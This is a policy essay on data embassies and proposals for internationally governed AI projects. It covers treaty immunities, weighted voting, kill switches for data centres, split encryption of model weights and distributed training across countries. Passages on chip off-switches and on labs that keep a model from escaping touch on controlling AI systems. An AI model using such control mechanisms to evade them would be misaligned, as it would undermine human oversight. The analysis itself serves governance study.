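Patrick Houtsch, the director of Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews that Estonia could have stored the same files with a commercial cloud company, but with weaker guarantees about protecting its information and knowing where it was. The location of the servers is secret, and only people with clearance can reach them, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*.

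### What Luxembourg promised

Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia is attached to the bill that approved it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017). Luxembourg must supply a fully working dedicated room, admit Estonia's authorised representative, and protect the room as well as it protects its own property. Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment.

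Estonia's server room in Luxembourg is inviolable. No Luxembourg judge, soldier or police officer may enter without the Estonian representative's approval, although the treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search the room or seize anything in it, even to enforce a court judgment. The equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process. All data Estonia stores there counts as state archives, which are also inviolable. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications, and Estonia may encrypt them.

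Either state can end the treaty by written notice, which takes effect after 24 months. Luxembourg must then return the machines and files to Estonia's representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This clause would matter most if an invader set up its own government in Tallinn and demanded the servers. The treaty doesn't define "legal representative", so Luxembourg would have to decide whose claim to accept.

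The two governments agreed quickly, signing a memorandum of understanding on 14 November 2016 and the treaty seven months later. Luxembourg's parliament voted for the treaty on 14 November 2017, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017).

### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

An embassy stands on the host state's territory and the host's law applies there, but the host's officials may not enter without permission. Estonian World quotes the common but mistaken claim that Estonia's physical embassies are its sovereign territory under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects diplomats and their missions.

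The Convention protects buildings that a state uses for its diplomatic mission, for example to represent itself and negotiate with the host. A server room is not used for either purpose. The Convention also protects a mission's archives wherever they are, but a national pension register is not obviously part of the archives of the Estonian embassy in Luxembourg. This is presumably why the treaty's preamble calls the Convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. According to Luxembourg's commentary on the bill, the site is not legally an embassy and the Convention does not apply to it.

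The treaty therefore copies only the diplomatic protections that a server room needs. It gives the people who look after the servers none of the personal immunity that diplomats have. A Luxembourg court could not have the servers searched or seized, but it could still summon an Estonian administrator who knows the passwords, unless that person has immunity on some other ground.

Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham argues that a state can effectively exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory by combining international law with suitable technology, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of the paper (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026). Estonia's case supports this as long as the host cooperates. Luxembourg has had good reason to cooperate, since it wants to become a trusted centre for other countries' data.

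### From state records to AI

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Newer plans go beyond storage and would let a country run AI on chips abroad, under its own law, when it lacks the land, electricity or money to house them at home.

The most detailed is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's technology regulator, CST (2025), opened for public comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. A hub is a data centre, or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three classes:

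- A *private hub* is for the exclusive use of a foreign government. Its treaty with Saudi Arabia would set out the immunities, which could cover staff as well as premises and data.
- An *extended hub* belongs to a foreign operator, which hosts data and services under a foreign country's law. That country must sign a treaty with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the operator follows the rules.
- In a *virtual hub*, a service provider chooses the law that governs a customer's content. It can choose only the law of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, and that country's courts then have exclusive jurisdiction over the content.

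Saudi Arabia would keep several ways to intervene. Local authorities could enter private hubs in an emergency, according to *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (Yates, 2025). They could also act against content in a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting it might harm the Kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased.

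The lawyers disagree about how much time a guest would then have to leave. Pinsent Masons reports at least 120 days for all hubs. Yates, who goes through the draft article by article, says that figure applies only to virtual hubs and that each treaty would set the period for the other two classes. His version is probably right, because a private hub's immunities also depend on its treaty. Estonia has two years to leave. Four months may be enough to copy a database, but a government that had to replace thousands of scarce AI chips would probably need longer.

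Saudi Arabia had apparently not enacted the law by mid-2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still lists it as a draft, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) leaves it out of a July list of the country's new AI and data rules.

Bahrain has enacted a law that lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments, if approved case by case. The World Economic Forum notes that a host can set up this kind of arrangement faster than a treaty. However, it gives the guest less security, because the host's parliament can amend its own statute without foreign consent, while Luxembourg needs Estonia's consent to amend the treaty between them.

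Companies have adopted the term too. In January 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 announced "Digital Embassies" and Greenshield, a system meant to keep a government in control of its AI workloads as they move between countries. MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable* (2026) reports that the offer draws on G42's partnership with Microsoft. A company can promise to keep a customer's data separate, but the host state must agree to exempt that data from the power of its courts and police.

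| Arrangement | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Treaty, 2017 | In force |
| Monaco in Luxembourg | Agreement, 2021 | Concluded |
| Bahrain's cloud law | National statute | Enacted |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | National statute, plus treaties for two classes of hub | Draft |
| G42's Digital Embassies | Company offer | Announced in January 2026 |
| World Economic Forum framework | Voluntary guidance | Published in May 2026 |

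Negotiators can start from the framework in the last row. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) lists questions that an agreement should settle, including which rules apply when a host invokes emergency powers and who has physical access. Only a few countries have formal data embassy agreements now. The research firm Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in volatile regions to have them by 2029, according to *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026).

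### What immunity does against the host

Luxembourg cannot veto what Estonia does with its own files, as long as the use fits the treaty's purpose. But it has a say over the hardware, because the treaty covers equipment that both governments have agreed on. This hardly matters for a pension register, but an AI developer needs new chips every few years. Each upgrade would require the host's consent under the same clause, as well as more of the host's electricity. The Saudi draft would give the host wider grounds to object because, Yates reports, a private hub must not compromise the Kingdom's infrastructure or digital goals.

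Under Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, a Luxembourg court cannot order the servers seized, and Luxembourg's government must give two years' notice before ending the arrangement. Neither rule physically stops someone from cutting the power or the network cable. Estonia could take such a breach to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. Each side has two months to appoint one. If the panel is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The treaty sets no penalty and does not guarantee service while the case is pending.

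Estonia can live with this risk because the Luxembourg site is a backup, so it would lose a public service only if its servers at home failed at the same time. A country that kept its only large AI cluster in a data embassy would immediately lose the services that ran on it. This could happen even if the host were not hostile. The World Economic Forum suggests time-limited protections in case the host's own demand for computing surges and leaves too little for guests.

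Legal immunity also doesn't protect a data embassy from a third country's weapons. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia, and airports and a stock market then stopped working, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Estonia placed its backup in an allied country far from the Russian border. A government that rents AI capacity in the Gulf may get plenty of electricity, but it may also be moving its data closer to a war.

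Luxembourg's promise covers "all data and information systems" that Estonia stores in the room, so it would cover the weights of an Estonian AI model. It forbids officials to search for the weights, but copying them would still be possible, and if it were done secretly, Estonia would have little evidence to show the arbitrators. Encryption protects stored weights if Estonia keeps the key, but weights in use need further technical protection.

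In a Saudi virtual hub, the power to read the content would mostly pass to another government. Yates reports that the designated country's authorities would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over it. A French company using such a hub would gain some protection from the Saudi government but none from the French government.

### The CLOUD Act and other foreign powers

A host state can give up only its own powers over a data embassy, so another state may still be able to demand the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is stored abroad.

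Suppose a German company keeps its model in a virtual hub in Saudi Arabia, and an American cloud company runs the hub. The Saudi law would give German courts exclusive jurisdiction over the model, but it could not bind an American court, which could order the cloud company to produce the model's files. If German law forbade the transfer, the cloud company would have to contest the order or break one country's law. The German company could limit the harm from such an order by encrypting its stored weights and keeping the key.

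Estonia's arrangement is less exposed to such an order. Estonia owns its equipment and Luxembourg's government supplies the data centre, so no American cloud company needs to hold the files. G42's offer is more exposed wherever it relies on Microsoft's cloud.

TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out of* (2026) reported on 30 November that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about the law.

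The CLOUD Act gives the United States access to data but no power to end a service. It can do that through sanctions and export controls, which it used against Karim Khan and in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Neither a Luxembourg-style treaty nor the Saudi draft would require an American company to keep serving a guest against such an order, or to sell it replacement chips.

Access to chips was part of the Saudi plan from the start. In 2025 analysts told Computer Weekly that the draft law could help Saudi Arabia obtain American AI chips blocked by export controls, because foreign operators would run their systems there with embassy-like status. The United States dropped those controls before Saudi Arabia had enacted the law, and Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips to the Saudi state investment fund. EnterpriseAM relays a Bloomberg report that data embassies could still let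 the United States control computing power on Saudi soil to keep military AI from reaching China. The embassies' immunity from Saudi law would then protect that American control.

According to Internet Policy Review, countries in the Global South may be buying a familiar form of dependence labelled as sovereignty. This criticism applies much more to a hub with American chips and an American operator than to Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg.

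## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal: weighted votes, kill switches and split weights

A data embassy restrains a host state that has no share in the guest's computers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the main host is also the largest owner. It outlines "Intelsat for AGI", a project in which the United States and its allies would build AGI together and make decisions by weighted vote. It adds kill switches and encrypted model weights that the founders could decrypt only together, two safeguards that Intelsat, the satellite organisation, never had.

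The author calls the note work in progress, has no current plans to continue the research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But the plan gives actual shares and thresholds, so readers can check whether they would do what the author wants, and some would not.

### Who would own the project

Nine states would found the organisation. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip industry, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. Other states, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could become members by buying shares.

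| Shareholders | Equity | Do the shares carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a state |

A state outside the project is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. The plan does not divide the 15% among the eight founders. Equal shares would give each 1.875%, but if the shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably fall below the 1% of investment that a state needs for a board seat.

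Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty in the note's appendix, a member would need the organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. In return, members would get profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. The organisation would own the models, and nothing in the draft entitles a member to its own copy of the weights.

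States in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the models over a network, and could trade in AI products. States that lost that status would lose both, so a vote on a country's standing would also decide whether to disconnect it by force.

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Forethought thinks the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the eight allies would owe about $150 billion for their 15%. That is far above anything Abecassis and colleagues project up to 2028, so the actual cost is very uncertain.

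### When American votes alone reach two thirds

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could pass or block any of these decisions alone.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including which company develops the AI, what limits to put on the AI's goals and behaviour, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

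If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% and the rest of the world has 48%. Major decisions need two-thirds, so none can pass without the United States, which needs another 14⅔ percentage points to pass one. The eight other founders together bring it to 67%, a third of a point more than it needs. If one founder with an average share refuses, the United States has to find votes among other states.

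The eight cannot block a decision by their votes alone, because blocking one takes more than a third of the total vote. Even with every state in good standing on their side, they would have only 25%.

But company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States, with its 52%, would by itself hold 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds.

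The organisation would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes on the first day, even if companies had bought nothing, and would drop below two thirds only as other states bought in.

The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members sharing the 10% for states in good standing would get profits but no votes.

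| Shares without a vote | Equity that votes | American share of the votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| The 10% for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| The 23%, if companies hold it or nobody has bought it | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States alone has two thirds of the votes once 22 points of equity carry no vote. If states in good standing don't vote, that happens once companies hold 12 of the 23 points for sale.

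The treaty could be drafted to prevent this by requiring two thirds of all equity, including shares that don't vote. Or, like Intelsat's first treaty, it could require a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's.

### The founders' rule, and its absence from the draft treaty

If the United States has two thirds of the votes, only the founders' rule restrains it. Under that rule it needs the support of five of its eight allies, so any four of them can block it, however few shares they own. This gives the allies much more influence than their 15% share does.

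The draft treaty leaves out the rule and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Amendments count as major decisions, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could amend the treaty by itself. The omission is probably an oversight, because the body of the note states the rule twice. The draft also leaves out the kill switches and the split weights, so it contains none of the three safeguards that matter most to the smaller founders.

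Even with the rule restored, someone would have to decide which matters count as major, and the draft provides no court to do so. The list of major matters covers when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw it from a particular user. The American majority could therefore argue that suspending a member's service was an ordinary matter, while the member would argue that it was "enforcement", which is on the list.

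The United States might be able to end foreign members' access without a board vote. The project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the models. The first two are American, the third belongs to an American group, and half of the machines would be in the United States. The draft gives the organisation no immunity from national law, so a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic in June 2026 could be enough to cut foreign members off.

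### A kill switch for every founder

The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought includes the switches to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

It is unclear whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, each of the nine founders would have a veto over the project's operation. New Zealand, for example, could turn off the machines running a new model after losing the vote on it, or threaten to do so beforehand to win the vote.

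Every extra switch holder also adds a risk of a wrongful shutdown. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 2% chance per year of triggering its switch wrongly, whether through error, a hack or bad faith. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. That leaves about a 17% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year, and about 60% over five years. The 2% is only an assumption, since nobody has run such a system.

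A threshold switch, which works only if several founders use it together, sharply lowers this risk but also makes a justified shutdown less likely. Suppose the United States does seize the data centres, and each of the eight allies has an even chance of daring to respond.

| Founders needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that the allies stop an American seizure |
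|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 64% |
| 6 | Less than one in a million | 14% |

On these assumptions, a threshold of two or three founders keeps most of the protection and prevents nearly all accidents. Requiring six, as for major decisions, would make the switch almost useless against the state it is meant to restrain. Both columns are too optimistic because a fault in shared software could trigger several switches at once, and American pressure could keep several allies from acting.

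Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a threshold switch for a different plan. Each country in a group holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to American data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If eight allies held keys and any six could stop the data centres by withholding messages, the data centres would need at least three messages to keep running. An ally that lost its internet connection would be counted as objecting, but the data centres would keep running with up to five allies silent.

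Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that a chip should stop unless it receives permission to run, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. He suggests licences that last for days, which would give the parties time to repair a broken connection but would also give a government that had seized the machines several days to use them. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again.

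Petrie designed his switch for future chips, mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government. He considers stopping a state that physically holds the chips a more ambitious problem, partly because states may be involved in designing and making them. The United States fits that description fairly well, since it would host half of the machines in this plan and is home to Nvidia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that mechanisms able to resist an adversary may be hard to design.

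The party that controls the building can shut it down without special technology. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found kill switches in four of eight proposals for international AI agreements. As a last resort, the paper itself relies on a simpler method, in which an operator cuts the power to a whole facility from a single point.

This makes the siting rule more dependable than the switches. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding states. If the US government seized its half, the allies could disconnect theirs or keep it for themselves without American cooperation. But the draft treaty would allow the whole foreign half to be in one country, and the other seven allies would then depend on that host.

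The plan acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept kill switches, and suggests that each founder instead own part of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. An accident would then do much less damage, but a founder that defected would also lose much less. If ownership followed equity, all eight allies together could destroy only 15% of the chips.

Neither version applies to chips outside the project. American companies own many more chips, and a government with a copy of the weights could run the model on those.

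### Six of nine to unlock the weights

Splitting the weights is meant to keep any one government from having such a copy. The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that any six together could unlock them. Forethought explained in a reply to a reader that the founders would hold only encrypted pieces.

A 6 of 9 rule treats all founders equally, whereas their votes are weighted. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States. Any of those 28 groups could open the encrypted file against American wishes if it had a copy. Releasing the weights without a two-thirds vote would break the treaty, but no technical barrier would prevent it. Any four founders could also keep a model locked by refusing to take part, even if the United States had two thirds of the votes and the founders' rule was no longer in the treaty.

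The project could also survive the loss of three parts, but if a fourth founder lost its part or permanently refused to provide it, the encrypted copy would be unusable.

All of this protects the weights only while they are stored. If six founders unlock a model so that it can run in Texas, whoever controls the machines there can copy it, and the founders cannot take back their consent. Founders who vote to deploy a model must therefore trust its host. They could run the model only in Canada, but they would then have to trust the host there.

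Training is an even bigger gap in the split-weights scheme, because the weights change throughout a run and sit in the chips' memory the whole time. If the main run takes place in the United States, a complete, readable model exists there before anyone has encrypted it or handed out the parts. The United States would also be most tempted to seize the model at that point. Splitting the weights does little to prevent this unless the chips can hide the weights from their operator or no single country hosts the whole run.

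### The case for letting one member dominate

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the plan needs to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project. It adds that if the United States runs everything else, the country is more likely to agree and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

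The argument from feasibility is that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, its allies are better off with a say over nine kinds of decision than with none. They could insist on having that say by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Forethought thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States, and it wants the allies to form a coalition first and negotiate together, as the Europeans did in 1964.

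Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives other reasons for fixed, weighted votes. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating digital citizens. It also favours several democratic governments over one, because if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. But under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the other governments could oppose an authoritarian United States only on the listed decisions, and only if the founders' rule or the technical safeguards held.

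The weakest part of the plan is its timing. Like Intelsat's first treaty, the draft leaves permanent arrangements to be negotiated later, in this case within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Yet Forethought also argues that the first project to build AGI could quickly gain enough of an advantage to act as a world government. If that is right, five years is much too long. The state that controlled the project when AGI was built would have little reason to give up control later, and the draft doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail.

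The draft doesn't clearly say when the five years begin, either. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. Appointing that committee is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably choose its members.

Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat had left open whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage. The kill switches and split weights are Forethought's attempt to make enforcement possible, but neither would work against a host that can copy a running model and has plenty of other chips.

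Forethought admits that the plan's group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, and defends it only as perhaps the best that is feasible. The author also worries about poor decisions, bureaucracy and the concentration of power that comes with a single project. In a footnote, the author reports having become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note.

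A slower start might expose some of these problems while they were still easy to fix. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes an American-led partnership with allies and companies. He would begin with a pilot project and increase investment gradually, depending on how it went. A pilot could test whether four founders can keep a model locked before they have one valuable enough to steal.

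### Open Global Investment: a veto for the company and one for its host

Bostrom doubts that governments would set up a treaty organisation in time, or find the money for it. Under his alternative, Open Global Investment, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to buyers worldwide, including foreign governments. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders out. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", and he doesn't claim great confidence in it.

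This arrangement has two main veto points. The company can decline to build or release an AI model, and the host government can forbid it. A project run by one government would have only the government's veto. The host government's veto applies to every company, but a company's own veto weakens if several compete, because another can sell the dangerous product it refuses to sell.

Foreign governments have no veto over the project as a whole. They can buy shares, regulate AI within their own borders, lobby Washington, rely on any treaties they have signed and, in some cases, sue. As a last resort they can seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom suggests his threshold kill switch as an optional extra, to discourage the United States from taking over the company.

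Shares may bring very little control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If the company's founders owned 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government that bought 20% of the company, the most he suggests allowing, would have 1.8%. His numbers are only an illustration, and he would prefer voting rights to be widely spread, but a company's current owners have no obvious reason to agree to that.

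| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release | The United States, or any four founders if their rule is in the treaty | The company or the host government |
| Who can disconnect a foreign user | The American majority, perhaps, and American law | The company or the host government |
| Who can read the weights | Any six founders, and whoever runs the machines | The company, and a host that seizes the machines |
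| What it needs before it can start | A treaty and a great deal of public money | Very little, since such companies already exist |

Bostrom's main argument for his model is that it could be set up quickly, since it needs no new institution. It also relies on property law that courts have long applied. He expects rich and powerful shareholders, American and foreign, to resist any attempt to seize a company they partly own. He accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style body, partly because a company pays most of its taxes to the country where it is incorporated.

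The June 2026 order tested part of this, and Anthropic's large outside investors did not protect it. The promises Bostrom wants from Washington would not have prevented the order either, since they cover confiscation but not restrictions on sales. He expects a host government to be tempted to restrict sales and keep the strongest AI from other nations. If it did, a foreign government with shares in the company would lose the service, and also lose money as revenue fell.

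## A partnership of middle powers and training spread across borders

Intelsat for AGI and Open Global Investment would both leave the most important machines within reach of the US government. Middle powers (mid-sized states such as Canada, Germany and Japan) could instead build a model without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues argued for this in their Blueprint of November 2025.

They argue that states unable to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, must choose between dependency and weakness. Adopting American or Chinese models makes a state dependent on a supplier that can copy its data, worsen the service or withhold the best version, but a state that avoids those models risks falling behind economically and militarily. Public services are especially exposed because citizens can't switch to another tax office the way a company can switch suppliers.

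The proposed solution is for middle powers to pool chips, researchers and data, train models together and guarantee members cheap access to them. The argument about researchers is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 are counted as having ties outside the United States and China, but that figure includes people who come from elsewhere and now work in California.

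*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website about the Blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Countries would train the model together and each run their own copy at home, so each member would presumably hold the weights.

### What the guarantee rests on

Abecassis and colleagues do not specify how members would enforce their guaranteed access. They deliberately leave such choices to the founders.

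- **Votes.** They want quick decisions, with member states supervising an appointed leadership that has a free hand in daily operations. They propose no voting shares, majority or blocking minority.
- **Exit.** They set no terms for withdrawal, suspension or expulsion, so it is unclear whether a departing member would keep its access or recover its money.
- **Custody of the weights.** They assume, for the sake of illustration, that members will license the models. A licence is permission to use a model, and the holder may or may not receive the file.

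They suggest that each member's access could depend on how much it contributes, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret because a small contributor might be guaranteed very little. They also point out that leading AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets. If a member left, its researchers would still know some of those secrets, whatever happened to the weights.

The Blueprint acknowledges in its notes that the partnership would still need American chips, and it assumes that sales will continue. Washington could not switch off a model that members already held and ran on their own chips, but it could make the next one much harder to train. Members could start by renting compute, though the Blueprint advises them to move away from foreign-owned machines over time. Renting would become riskier if the Remote Access Security Act became law. The Future Society's *What compute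 on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) lists that bill among the legal tools the United States could use to switch off access to frontier AI infrastructure.

### An aircraft maker or a sealed laboratory

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is clearer about who would hold the model. It follows the example of Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany created to compete with American companies, and that Britain and Spain later joined. Each country would choose a national entity, such as the French company Mistral or the Japanese public laboratory RIKEN. These entities would share pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. Each would then adapt the resulting model to its country's language, culture and data, own that version, and run it in local data centres.

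The brief compares the national entities to airlines that own their Airbus planes. An airline that falls out with Airbus can keep flying for a while, but it can't get new planes. A national entity in the same position would keep its model but not get the next one. The brief also proposes a single shared online service through which customers would reach the models. Anyone who relied only on that service could lose access, even if their country held a copy of the weights.

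Tan and colleagues propose starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, letting managers make commercial decisions, avoiding permanent national quotas and planning in advance how to close the company if it fails. They leave the company's legal form open. They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing time, using existing open models. Building it would test whether the laboratories can work together, but not whether they can train a frontier model. Taylor and Tan report in *AI Multilateralism* that a cross-border prototype now exists.

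An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes that such a laboratory give its base models away. No member could then lose a model it had downloaded, and there would be no secret weights to steal. But a state that paid nothing would get the same models as one that paid billions, so governments would need another reason to contribute.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, starts from the dangers of advanced AI. It draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, for operating rules and decision-making. It also examines how to prevent leaks of secret research and how the joint lab should respond to global security threats.

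A laboratory built for containment would have good reason to refuse members their own copies, since each copy is another place from which the model could escape. Members would then depend on the laboratory's service and on the state that hosts it. The Airbus plan protects them better from disconnection but creates more places from which the model could be stolen. The Blueprint doesn't choose between these risks.

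### How distant sites train one model

The way members train also determines who can read the weights. Training consists of many small adjustments to the weights, called steps. Chips in a single cluster normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training lets distant sites exchange results much less often. A widely used method called DiLoCo works in rounds:

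1. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how its weights have changed during the round and sends out the changes.
4. A coordinator, or the sites themselves, combine the changes into one update.
5. Every site applies the update, and the next round begins.

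Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that training for 500 steps between exchanges cut the required bandwidth 500-fold, with a small loss in performance.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and the sites are linked at 100 gigabits per second. Sending all the weights takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, the chips spend 89% of their time waiting. Exchanging weights only after every 500 steps reduces that to less than 2%.

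Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Going from one site to eight effectively divides the training compute by 1.5, wasting about a third of it. If the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, four sites waste about a quarter. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would effectively divide the compute by six, but a partnership of states would have far fewer sites.

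The coordinator gains some power over the members. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reserves "distributed" for training with a central coordinator, and calls training on community-provided machines without one "decentralised". A coordinator could exclude a site by ignoring its changes to the model and no longer sending it updates. The site would keep its copy of the model from the last round it joined.

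Public research centres are still testing this on a small scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model with 0.6 billion weights across supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands, in a run that let sites join late and leave on schedule. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* sets out a plan to train a model more than 50 times larger, using the Finnish supercomputer and computers at the University of Turin. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, argue for a partnership but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models.

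Abecassis and colleagues also point to a Franco-British project on federated learning, a form of distributed training in which each site keeps its own data. They write that it lets countries pool compute "without compromising sovereignty". That is true of the data, but when sites train complete copies of the model, the method does not keep the weights from the hosts.

### What Europe could pool

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find that distributed training would ease two of Europe's three main obstacles, electricity and politics. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and applications for grid connections can proceed in different countries at the same time. Politically, distributed training would help because more states would get a data centre and EuroHPC already provides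 a framework for working together.

Distributed training does not supply the missing chips. By the report's count, Europe had computing power equal to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, and the United States had roughly 1.4 million. If all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, Europe will have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe would rise from about 9% of the American total to 16% at most, but the gap would grow from 1.3 million to more than 16 million.

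A joint run could use only part of Europe's stock, since much of it presumably has other users. If the partners did gather all 123,000 at four sites, splitting the work between the sites would reduce their output to that of about 94,000 in one place. That would still be far more than any of the four sites had alone.

New machines are also behind schedule. The Blueprint assumed there would be five European gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, but the European Commission now aims for mid-2028.

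### Four sites and three ways to place the weights

Suppose four countries plan a training run of 100 days at sites A, B, C and D, which have 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 identical chips. For now, this example ignores the efficiency lost by training across separate sites.

If every site trains a full copy, no country can stop the run by leaving. If D leaves halfway through, the others have 90% of the chips and finish about six days late. If A leaves, they have 60% and finish 33 days late. A country that leaves keeps the half-trained model's weights from the last round, but these protect a large member much better than a small one. A could finish the model alone in 125 days, while D would need 500, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

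D also has little bargaining power. At the rate of loss that Epoch AI reports, adding a fourth site reduces the group's effective compute by about 6%. D increases the number of chips by 11%, so it is still worth including, but a site with fewer than about 5,000 chips would slow the others down. Yet even the smallest host can read the whole model, and a thief could steal it by breaking into any one of the four sites.

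The countries could instead divide a single copy of the model. An AI model is made of layers, each processing the output of the one before. A could hold the first 40% of the layers, B the next 30%, C the next 20% and D the last 10%. Results would pass from A to D and corrections would travel back during every training step, so the sites would need much faster links than DiLoCo requires. The hosts could read the whole model only if all four worked together.

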